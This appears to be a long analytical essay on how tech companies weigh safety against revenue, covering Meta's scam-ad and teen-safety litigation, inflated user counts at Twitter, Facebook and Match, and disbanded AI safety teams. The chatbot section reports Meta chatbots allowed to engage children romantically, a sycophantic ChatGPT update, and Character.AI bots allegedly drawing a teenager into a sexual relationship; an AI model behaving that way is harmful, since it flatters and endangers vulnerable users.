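Meta argues that fraud hurts its business because users and honest advertisers dislike it. Its *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reports that complaints about scam ads had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months. Some of the leaked documents support Meta's claim that it is trying to reduce scams. They include plans to halve scam ads in certain markets and messages from managers congratulating staff on reducing scams.

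Since the leak, Meta has said that it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). In March 2026, it announced that it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026).

The number of removals is weak evidence of progress, because it can rise when enforcement improves or when scammers submit more ads. The 92% figure also leaves out every scam ad that neither Meta nor its users caught. Comparing 159 million removed ads with 15 billion showings a day makes little sense, since Meta can show a single ad thousands of times.

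Complaints are more informative because they depend on what users see, but people may stop complaining if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that each week users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but users who got no response may also have stopped reporting ads. But that would explain the whole decline only if users had become half as willing to report scam ads in little more than a year. The number of scam ads people saw therefore probably fell, though perhaps by less than half.

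Meta could settle much of this by publishing the share of ad views that go to scams. It already publishes a similar figure for violent and graphic content, which made up 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook, according to its 2026 report.

Even with fewer scams, Meta could still have been doing worse than its competitors. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded, "It is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." The document doesn't explain why. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. The regulator's figures come from outside the company and don't depend on the leak, though they partly reflect how many people use Meta's apps.

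### Fines and lawsuits

Meta expected to pay penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads. According to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion that Meta earned from the riskiest ads every six months almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone told Reuters that this was not company policy.

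This is close to Becker's calculation, in which an offender compares the gain with the expected penalty. But Meta gained less from keeping the riskiest ads than the $7 billion a year they brought in, because other advertisers would have replaced some of that revenue. If they would have replaced 90% of it, Meta gained only $700 million a year, less than the largest penalty it expected. If they would have replaced half, Meta gained $3.5 billion a year, far more than that penalty.

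The possible penalties now look much larger. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. The fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings (Bot Mutiny, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026) and can still contest them.

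The Commission's investigation is useful evidence because it drew on Meta's answers to its questions and on complaints from regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria, as well as on published material. The Commission found that the risk from scam ads had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. This casts some doubt on the progress Meta reports, although a broad assessment of risk could stay the same even if the number of scam ads fell.

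American lawsuits add less, since they rely heavily on the same leak. Santa Clara County, in California, sued Meta in May 2026 on the basis of its lawyers' investigation and public documents. Its complaint quotes the words "those fines would be much smaller than Meta's revenue from scam ads" as Meta's own conclusion, but the reporter wrote them.

The county also makes the more serious allegation that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to hit revenue targets, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). It alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. The closest leaked document, from 2025, describes Meta's concern that an abrupt fall in scam revenue could affect its business projections, which is a much weaker claim. Meta replied that the reporting "distorts our motives and ignores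 the full range of actions we take" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. In announcing the suit, the state Attorney General's Office described the 10% share as a fact that Meta knew, although it was a projection that Meta says was too high. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta called the suit "unfounded". If either case reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs can ask for documents that nobody leaked, such as Meta's revised estimate and any record of what Zuckerberg told the China team.

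## Court records on teenagers using Instagram and companion chatbots

Lawsuits over teenagers' use of Instagram have reached discovery, the stage of an American civil case in which each side can demand the other's internal records and question its employees under oath. A company has to hand over even studies that were never leaked, and a witness who lies about them risks prosecution. In one group of cases against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, one filing ran to 5,807 pages. A federal judge ordered its release in October 2025, according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs*.

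The most detailed source on Instagram is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by several school districts. The districts wanted to convince a judge that their case should go to trial, so they quoted the documents that helped them. The legal test also helped them, because a judge at that stage has to read the evidence in the way that most favours the side resisting the motion, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains in a parallel case brought by 29 states. The court let both the states' case and the first school district's case go ahead, which means it found that a jury could reasonably believe the plaintiffs, without deciding whether they were right.

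An extract can also look worse than it is. The districts cite a technical document that let changes to Meta's ranking algorithm, which chooses what people see, worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. They call this shocking, and Meta's own expert conceded that it might protect teenagers less than it should. The wider limit may simply reflect the smallest change engineers could detect, because measurements of smaller groups are noisier. The districts say elsewhere that teenagers make up 18% of daily users, and random error in a group that size is about 2.4 times as large as in the whole population. Even if this explains the wider limit, teenagers would still get less protection.

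### Two verdicts and a settlement

In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as KGM said she became addicted to social media as a child. In March 2026, a jury awarded her $6 million, half in punitive damages, and assigned 70% to Meta and the rest to Google, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jurors split 10–2 on negligence, Daily Journal reported. Both companies disputed the verdict. The verdict concerns one person and the apps' overall design, so it doesn't establish that any single decision caused her illness.

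In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about its platforms' safety, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second trial in the case without a jury, and in August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). He found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement, that these features harmed teenagers, and that its platforms were a significant contributing cause of the state's youth mental health crisis (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal (The Piñon Post, *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund*, 2026).

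The states' trial against Meta in Oakland, California, opened on 18 August and ended eight days later, when the two sides announced a $17 billion settlement. Meta had denied the allegations in court (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*), and no jury decided whether they were true. The trial left a few days of sworn testimony and the documents that lawyers showed the jury.

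### Four safety proposals

Most of what is known about individual design decisions comes from the districts' brief, so it consists of allegations supported by quoted documents. The table lists four of these decisions.

| Proposal | Expected benefit | Expected cost to Meta | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make teenagers' accounts private by default (2019) | 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions by direct message each day | 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year; in a later estimate, 2.2% of daily teenage users after five years | Leaders the districts don't name | Weaker version in March 2021; all teenagers by the end of 2024 |
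| Hide like counts (2019) | People less likely to feel worse about themselves | 1% of ad revenue and 0.29% of time spent | Leaders, after a review with Zuckerberg | Optional setting in 2021 |
| Keep a ban on cosmetic surgery filters (2020) | No figure, but most of 18 experts advised a ban | Some loss of growth, with no figure | Zuckerberg | Ban lifted in May 2020 |
| Turn on break reminders by default (2021) | Not tested | Not tested | Leaders the districts don't name | Optional at launch; on by default for teenagers since 2024 |

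A researcher who had interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles made the first proposal to give younger people private accounts by default. Almost all of the interviewees thought younger people should start that way. In April 2020, managers told the well-being researchers that the default would not change, then asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers wrote that limiting contact would stop new users from forming good connections with strangers.

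Meta considered the launch again that August. Its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching, and only the growth team opposed it. Meta didn't launch, which is a clear case of a growth estimate outweighing the advice of nearly every other team.

The version Meta released in March 2021 covered only new users under 16, who were asked to choose between a public and a private account, with "private" already selected. Meta also promised to stop adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them. Eleven months later, staff found that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults, partly because the system let through senders whose age Meta didn't know.

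The districts treat the estimated benefit with too little caution. They multiply 5.4 million by 365 and describe the result as 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors", but the figure they quote covers unwanted direct messages and does not separate out those sent by adults. One employee complained that the 2021 version had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". A stronger version might have done better, or the estimate might have been too high.

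In 2019, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, announced a test that hid like counts. Staff found that hiding the counts reduced how often people compared their likes with others', and one called it a rare change that could help almost everyone. Zuckerberg saw "something nice about not quantifying" likes but doubted that a full launch would be positive. Meta instead made hiding like counts optional, and 0.72% of users turned the option on.

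Nobody outside Meta can say whether that was a bad trade, because the districts give the revenue loss as a percentage but describe the well-being gain only as "statistically significant". A very small improvement can meet that standard in a large enough test. Comparing likes less often is also only a step towards better mental health. Safety staff still had a fair complaint. One wrote that managers had set the bar for well-being improvements "too high to be achievable". Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to stop showing like counts to under-18s, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

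It is clear who made the decision only in the case of the filters, which reshape a person's face as plastic surgery would. Zuckerberg let people make and share them but told staff not to promote them in Instagram's gallery. A senior executive wrote to him that this wasn't "the right call given the risks", and mentioned a teenage daughter who had been in hospital twice, partly for body dysmorphia. Managers worried that users would go elsewhere for the filters, the same problem Acme and Bolt face when neither can drop a feature alone without losing users to the other.

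Instagram's Take a Break reminder suggests that people stop after scrolling for a while. George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team, testified in Oakland that his team wanted it on by default for younger teenagers. They didn't get approval, he said, because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). According to the districts' documents, managers wouldn't even allow a test, so nobody found out how much the default would help teenagers or hurt those metrics. The managers considered the default a "one-way door", because Meta would look bad if it launched the feature and then withdrew it.

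Meta predicted that more than 99% of teenagers wouldn't use the optional version of the reminder. SBS reported that documents shown in Oakland put adoption at 1.8%. The districts give 0.45%, perhaps for a different period or group. Meta told the public that over 90% of teenagers who set a reminder kept it. That can be true even though few teenagers have one. At 1.8% adoption and 90% retention, about 16 in 1,000 would have a reminder.

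Meta launched the optional version after estimating that it would not affect time spent or revenue. This fits the prediction that managers approve safety measures that have little effect on usage or revenue and delay those that visibly reduce either, though the districts had no reason to quote exceptions.

Some safety proposals failed because of staffing costs rather than concerns about growth. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that in 2020 the app had no specific option for reporting child sexual abuse material. When she raised this, colleagues told her that building one would be too much work and that Meta would then have to review the reports.

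### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

In late 2019, Meta designed an experiment to compare randomly chosen people who gave up Facebook and Instagram for a month with people who kept using them. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta called off further work and decided internally that media coverage had tainted the results, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

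The objection has some merit, because participants knew they had quit, and anyone who had read that Facebook was bad for people might have expected to feel better without it. But researchers could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, then checked whether only those who expected to feel better did. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, doubted that media coverage could explain the whole effect. The districts don't say how large the effect was.

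They also don't quote any estimate of lost engagement, so this wasn't the same kind of decision as the one about like counts. But it affected such decisions, because a safety team that can't measure a benefit has little evidence to counter a growth team's forecast. An employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like tobacco companies that had withheld their research on cigarettes.

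Senators asked Meta in writing whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. Meta answered "No" in December 2020, after the pilot. The districts call this a lie. The answer might have been literally true of the pilot, since the result the districts quote doesn't separate out teenage girls, but it gave senators no hint of what Meta had found.

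### Béjar's surveys and testimony

Arturo Béjar led a safety engineering team at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and consulted for Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. In July 2021, an internal survey he had worked on found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. More than 8% of that age group said they had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on the app in the previous week, according to *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary of the brief by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project.

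Béjar testified in Oakland that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged. Meta's public reports give the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, which can be tiny even if many people are affected. If one in 10,000 posts viewed showed self-harm and each teenager saw 2,000 posts a week, the published rate would be 0.01%, yet about 18% of teenagers would see at least one such post in a given week. Counting views also leaves out much of what happens in private messages. Biedscheid found that the reports didn't adequately disclose the risks to young users.

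Survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as an unwanted advance, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to answer. Counting formal complaints would still be a worse measure because, according to testimony the districts cite, only 1% of people who have a bad experience on Instagram finish reporting it.

In New Mexico, Béjar described how a system built to match people with their interests also serves predators. If someone's interest is little girls, he said, Instagram "will be really good at connecting you with little girls". In a 2019 document, Meta's staff reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers (adults who approach children for sex). The New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied on both Béjar's account and the 2019 document.

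Béjar also testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). This is the opinion of a prominent critic who stopped working with the company in 2021, and it deserves less weight than his survey.

### Meta's defence

Mosseri told the Oakland jury that Take a Break was one of many safety features Instagram had launched and tried to improve. The largest change came in 2024 with Teen Accounts, which restrict who can contact teenagers and what they see. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The states had sued by then, so Teen Accounts don't show what Meta would have done without outside pressure. They also work only if Meta knows who is a teenager, and the districts cite an internal estimate that 30% to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults.

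Meta's more fundamental argument is that social media addiction isn't an accepted diagnosis. The two main manuals of mental disorders don't list it. The federal judge replied that a jury could understand "addictive" in its ordinary sense, to describe apps designed to make teenagers use them compulsively in ways that harm them. Zuckerberg agreed in a deposition that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

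The share of users counted as addicted depends on the definition. In a 2018 survey of 20,000 Facebook users, Meta's researchers classed 3.1% as severely addicted and another 55% as mildly addicted. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use. Campaigners usually combine the 2018 figures into a single total of 58%, which makes the mild cases sound severe.

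The files also offer some support for the view that trust is good business. In 2023, Meta's researchers found that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. Managers therefore had a commercial reason to help these teenagers, though they would still have had to weigh the loss of those who left against the extra time that the others spent.

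Whether Instagram causes mental illness is harder to establish. Meta points out that the share of American adolescents with a major depressive episode fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024. The decline suggests that other causes matter, such as the pandemic, but it doesn't show that Instagram has no effect. Likewise, New Mexico's figures show that depressive episodes there doubled over about a decade, but that could also have several causes.

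Zachary Ward, an expert witness in New Mexico, estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. That was 21% of all children with such a concern, which implies that nearly half of the state's children that age had one, so his category must be broad. Ward drew on published research and adjusted for other causes recorded in a 2023 survey. But as with chatbots and loneliness, a survey taken at one time can't fully rule out that unhappiness leads to heavier use.

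His estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's. Biedscheid acknowledged that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share responsibility, and that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a child's intimate images. He also found that Meta's platforms are valuable to many people.

The dispute over mental illness matters a great deal for damages but less for judging how Meta made its decisions, because managers turned down a benefit that Meta's own staff had estimated. Unwanted sexual messages from strangers are harmful whether or not Instagram is addictive.

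### Meta's chatbots and Character.AI

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to engage children in romantic conversation. Meta confirmed that the rules document was genuine, called the passages about children mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Error is a less believable explanation here than for ChatGPT's sycophantic update, because someone at Meta had to write the rule and others had to approve it, while OpenAI's model picked up flattery in training.

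*Meta's Secrets to Success*, on the Online Journalism Awards site, says Zuckerberg overruled safety staff who had warned that sexualised and flattering chatbots could endanger vulnerable users. The page presents the reporting for a prize, so it gives the strongest version of the story. New Mexico's lawyers later filed internal messages about the same dispute. Meta replied that the state had picked the messages selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

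Biedscheid mentions the chatbots only briefly in his findings. Based on evidence from an expert in online child exploitation, he found that harmful engagement extends to sexualised conversations with them. That supports the warnings about the risk, but it doesn't show who overruled whom. There is also no public estimate of how much engagement Meta expected to lose by following its safety staff's advice, so the trade-off is less clear than it was for private accounts.

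Parents have sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, alleging that the company's chatbots had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into an emotional and sexual relationship before he killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury has decided whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths in these cases.

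By then, the company had given up a product that its younger users valued. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, though they could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. Under-18s made up less than 10% of its users by self-reported age, so it may have risked several times the 2.2% loss that Instagram's growth team had thought too high. But it acted a year after Garcia sued, when keeping teenagers had become expensive too. Any evidence that its safety staff had proposed the ban earlier would be in internal messages that a trial might have made public.

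## Usage counts that include fake accounts

Character.AI gave up real users when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. A platform that deletes fake accounts loses only part of its user count, but investors, advertisers and bonus plans may depend on that count.

Suppose Acme reported 1,000,000 daily users last quarter and has 1,020,000 now, a rise of 2%. Its safety team then finds and deletes 30,000 fake accounts. Acme has to report 990,000 users, a fall of 1%, although no real person has left. It could correct last quarter's figure too. If 28,000 of last quarter's accounts were fake, the real number rose from 972,000 to 990,000, still a rise of nearly 2%. But Acme would then have to admit that it had overstated its audience to advertisers by almost 3%.

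Acme also has a commercial reason to delete fake accounts, because they don't buy what its advertisers sell. Duplicate accounts are often harmless, such as when someone keeps one for work and one for friends. Acme can leave those alone and stop counting them as separate people.

Twitter, Facebook and the dating company Match were each accused of profiting from fake accounts. Each company decided for itself what to count or which accounts to treat as suspect.

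| Company | What was at stake | What staff knew | Cost of a correction | What courts established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Daily users who could see ads | Allegedly, that managers didn't want a full count of bots | Unknown | Nothing about the count |
| Facebook | People an ad could reach | Removing duplicates would lower the figure by about 10% | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year, by staff estimates | Accounts outnumbered people; no ruling on fraud |
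| Match | Messages that prompted people to subscribe | Software had flagged the senders as likely frauds | At most about 250,000 subscribers over two years | Nothing about the messages |

### Twitter's "monetizable" users

Twitter reported "monetizable daily active users", or mDAU, instead of all active users (Fortune, 2022). The count left out accounts that Twitter had identified as spam bots or didn't think it could earn money from. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from November 2020 to January 2022, criticised the metric in a whistleblower complaint made public in August 2022. In a passage quoted by Vice, his lawyers wrote that the metric let Twitter "report numbers that would reassure shareholders and advertisers".

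Under this definition, deleting a known bot doesn't lower mDAU, because Twitter has already excluded it, but a bot that nobody has identified still counts. Twitter's managers therefore had little reason to protect known bots, but they had a reason not to look for more. Zatko called this "deliberate ignorance", according to WHYY's *A former employee accuses Twitter of big security lapses*.

The Press Herald reported that Zatko also alleged executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing daily users, but nothing explicitly for reducing spam. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task problem, in which a worker rewarded for only one task tends to neglect the other. But advertisers put some pressure on Twitter to reduce bots because, as Zatko's lawyers noted, an advertiser who pays to reach bots will conclude that the ads don't work.

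Zatko's complaint is weaker evidence of an inflated count than it may seem. Twitter estimated that fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) were fake or spam accounts. The columnist Matt Levine, cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, pointed out that Zatko accepted this estimate. Zatko objected that Twitter said too little about the bots it left out of the count. Elon Musk, who was trying to back out of a $44 billion deal to buy Twitter, argued that the count itself included too many bots.

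Twitter had overstated its mDAU, but for a different reason. In its first-quarter 2022 results, it disclosed that since 2019 it had counted all of a person's linked accounts as active whenever that person used the main one. This inflated the count by up to 1.9 million users, or less than 1% of the total. The company's spam estimate allowed for a much larger error, since 5% of about 215 million users is nearly 11 million.

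Twitter called Zatko's account a "false narrative" (Zahn and Katersky, 2022, *Whistleblower alleges Twitter deceived regulators on security and spam*). According to a summary by theSkimm, Twitter also said that the total number of bots wasn't a useful figure and that it removed more than a million spam accounts on a typical day. Like Meta's count of removed scam ads, the number of removals is weak evidence of progress.

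Zatko alleged that Twitter had "no appetite" for a full count of bots because the result could damage the company's reputation and value. It is unclear how much a count would have harmed the company. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the dispute over bots reached trial, so no court ruled on it.

### Facebook's "Potential Reach"

Facebook showed advertisers an estimate of how many people an ad could reach, called Potential Reach. Before an advertiser chose an audience, the estimate for the United States was more than 200 million adults, but Facebook was counting accounts rather than people. Advertisers sued in August 2018, after an industry group reported that in every US state, Facebook's estimate exceeded the population.

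The advertisers' law firm, Cohen Milstein, obtained internal messages and quoted them in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion for Class Certification* (2021). The lawyers picked passages that helped their clients, and the public version is partly redacted. The employees who wanted to correct the number worked on advertising, not safety. Yaron Fidler, the product manager for Potential Reach, led a team that planned to use a model to detect when one person has several accounts. This would have lowered the number of "people" by about 10% worldwide without deleting any accounts.

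Fidler wrote that the effect on revenue was "significant" but that it was "revenue we should have never made". Staff estimated the loss at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Facebook's ad revenue in 2017 was about $40 billion, so even $200 million would be 0.5% of it. When Meta later limited how much revenue its team vetting scam advertisers could cost it, the limit was less than a third of that share.

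In April 2018, Alex Schultz, a senior analytics executive, blocked the change. Another executive complained to him that the existing estimates were "deeply wrong". The advertisers' lawyers say he blocked it because of revenue. But six months earlier, Schultz had told a colleague he was comfortable using the model for whole countries and age groups, so he may also have doubted its accuracy for smaller audiences.

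Fidler then proposed keeping the number but labeling it "accounts". David Fischer, the chief revenue officer, replied that this would be costly because advertisers liked the idea of reaching real people. Fidler gave in, though he noted that nobody had estimated what the word "people" was worth. That July, an employee asked, "how long can we get away with the reach overestimation?"

Around August 2018, staff found that Potential Reach also included users who hadn't seen an ad in the past 30 days. An engineer thought this inflated the figure by 15% to 50%, and Fidler called it "a lawsuit waiting to happen". Facebook fixed the error in March 2019, seven months after the advertisers sued. That correction was probably larger than the one Schultz had blocked, so Facebook was willing to give up some inflated figures, at least after it was sued.

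Meta replies that Potential Reach was only an estimate and that advertisers pay for the ads that run, not for the audience they might reach. MediaPost's *Meta Seeks To Nix Class-Action Over Inflated Ad Metrics* reports that the advertisers' experts put the inflation in Potential Reach at 10% to 50%, while Meta's expert considered it trivial for targeted campaigns.

The advertisers argue that the inflated number raised everyone's prices, because Facebook sells ad space by auction. If advertisers expect a larger audience and spend 1% more in total on the same amount of ad space, the average price rises by 1%, even for an advertiser who ignored Potential Reach. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) says that 11 million advertisers overpaid by billions of dollars. The lawyers had earlier estimated that the median advertiser lost no more than $32, so most of the claimed loss must fall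 on a minority of bigger spenders.

The staff estimates partly support each side. A $400 million loss would have been about 1% of revenue, which suggests that most advertisers would hardly have changed their budgets if the audience had looked 10% smaller. But the lawyers say these estimates rested on very conservative assumptions, and another Facebook study found that removing Potential Reach altogether would cost 8% to 9% of revenue. Advertisers cared about having the number, even if they didn't react strongly to its exact size.

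No jury has heard the advertisers' case against Meta. In the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Certify Class and Daubert Motions* (2022), Judge James Donato allowed the advertisers to sue as a group. Two of the three judges in the Ninth Circuit's *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) upheld the part of that order on damages. They wrote that accounts had always outnumbered people, but that the two sides disagreed about by how much. They did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud.

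Donato scheduled the trial for 14 October 2025 but cancelled it eight days before it was due to start. The Northern District of California's *Order re Arbitration* (2025) attributes the cancellation to the federal government shutdown, whereas Cohen Milstein's *Facebook User Reach Litigation* attributes it to a last-minute appeal by Meta. In August 2025, Meta had asked Donato to order private arbitration for everyone who bought ads after May 2018, except the two lead plaintiffs. He refused in December because Meta had spent seven years fighting the case in court. Meta appealed in 2026, and the Ninth Circuit had not set a hearing date when MediaPost published *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid*.

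### Match's messages from suspected scammers

Match.com lets people join for free but charges them to read and answer messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said 25% to 30% of the people who signed up each day were suspected scammers, the National Law Review reported.

When Match's software flagged an account as likely fraudulent, the company held back the account's messages to paying subscribers until staff had reviewed it. But when a flagged account contacted non-subscribers, Match still emailed them that someone was interested, and they had to subscribe to find out more. The FTC sued in 2019. According to PPC Land's description of the complaint, which covers June 2016 to May 2018, Match confirmed that 87.8% of the accounts whose messages it had held back were fraudulent. In that period, it sent 2.25 million non-subscribers about 4 million communications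 that it would have withheld from subscribers.

More than 250,000 of those people subscribed within 24 hours. The FTC also cites 499,691 subscriptions bought within 24 hours of an advertisement for a fraudulent message, a count that probably includes messages from scammers whom Match hadn't yet flagged. Some of the 250,000 would have subscribed anyway, so that figure is an upper limit on the subscribers Match would have lost over those two years by holding back flagged messages from everyone. To estimate the actual loss, the FTC would have needed the subscription rate among similar people who received no such message.

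Match's treatment of the two groups is better evidence of what the company knew than anything in the Twitter complaint. Match considered its software reliable enough to protect subscribers, even though a mistake could make them miss a message from a genuine admirer too. That weakens any argument that Match left the other group unprotected because it feared such mistakes. Fixing this would also have been simple, because the company already had a system for holding messages back.

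None of this was proved in court. In March 2022, a federal judge dismissed the FTC's two charges about fraudulent messages under Section 230, a law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The remaining charges concerned Match's guarantees, billing disputes and cancellation process. Match agreed to pay $14 million in August 2025 and said it "admits no liability", according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025). The changes listed on the FTC's *Match Group, Inc* page don't mention the messages either, so the settlement shows little about what a company risks by using suspected scammers to sell subscriptions.

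### What AI companies count

No AI company is widely known to have kept fake accounts in its user count against the advice of its safety staff. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders may never hear about such disputes. Most of what they know about the one inside Facebook came from a lawsuit.

AI companies also have to decide what to count. Some people have separate accounts for work and home, or open a second one when they reach the limit on free messages. One person can write a program that operates hundreds of accounts. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, may also use a person's account while they are asleep. Readers can't tell from a headline figure, such as ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, how the company treated any of these cases.

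Suppose a million people chat with Acme's chatbot each week. Some of them also use second accounts, which add 60,000 active accounts, and programs run 20,000 more. The chatbot also carries out scheduled tasks for 40,000 people who don't open the app that week. Acme could then report anything from 1,000,000 to 1,120,000 weekly users, depending on how it defines a user. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to count the 40,000, since they did ask for the tasks.

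An AI company has a stronger financial reason than a social network to remove fake accounts, because it pays for computing power whenever one gets an answer from its chatbot. An idle fake profile on a social network costs almost nothing. Whether the savings from removing fake accounts outweigh the benefit of a higher user count depends on how much investors care about growth compared with costs.

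An inflated count can also make harm look rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania. If 10% of the accounts it counted were duplicates or bots that never showed such signs, the share among real people would be about 0.078%.

### OpenAI's $70 billion revenue figure

A company's headline number can be too high even when no fake accounts or safety team are involved. In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (its recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion. The next month, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion.

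The difference came from sales through partners. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider that keeps $30, Anthropic can report $100 in revenue and list the $30 as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI reports only its own share, which here would be $70. Both companies keep the same amount, and both methods comply with American accounting rules. According to Mills's sources, OpenAI had produced the $70 billion figure because investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

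The higher figure was therefore a reasonable measure of something else, much as Potential Reach counted accounts but was presented as a count of people. OpenAI's usual accounting fits the lower figure much better, since the $10 billion it reportedly took in during the third quarter comes to $40 billion a year, and a growing company's September sales would be above the quarter's average.

Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI companies' shares fell after the lower figure came out. OpenAI's customers had not cut their spending. Managers who expect a correction to lower their share price have a reason to delay it, whether the error comes from their accounting or from fake accounts.

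## Whether safety teams survive: team histories, interviews and surveys

A safety team that loses one dispute can try again at the next launch if the company still has a safety team. Meta's China anti-fraud team lasted less than a year, and since 2024 OpenAI has disbanded or reorganized at least six groups that worked on safety. However, many members of those OpenAI groups moved to other teams in the company, and several of the groups had never threatened its revenue.

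The table covers 13 teams and one post. In most rows, whether the team's work threatened revenue is a judgement, because companies rarely publish estimates of this.

| Team | Formed | Task | Threat to revenue | Fate | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Civic Integrity | After the 2016 US election | Election interference and political misinformation | Yes, when fixes reduced engagement | Became part of a larger team, December 2020 | To use election methods on other subjects |
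| Microsoft Ethics and Society | About 2017 | Helping product teams foresee harm | Mainly through delay | Layoffs of all remaining members, March 2023 | Other teams continue the work |
| Twitter trust and safety | 2008 | Abuse, hate and manipulation | Mixed, since it also reassured advertisers | Deep cuts from November 2022 | Losses of $4 million a day |
| Meta Responsible AI | By 2019 | Fairness and other harms in Meta's AI | Possibly, through delay | Most staff moved to AI products, 2023 | To bring staff closer to products |
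| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 | Controlling AI that is smarter than people | No, but it needed computing power | Ended May 2024; staff moved | To spread the work across research |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | By 2024 | Advice on preparing for very capable AI | No | Ended October 2024; staff moved | Supported its leader's decision to leave |
| OpenAI Model Behavior | By 2023 | ChatGPT's tone, including sycophancy | Yes, it criticised a version that users returned to more | Joined a model-training group, September 2025 | To bring it closer to model development |
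| OpenAI Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Explaining the company's mission | No | Ended early 2026; staff moved | Routine reorganisation |
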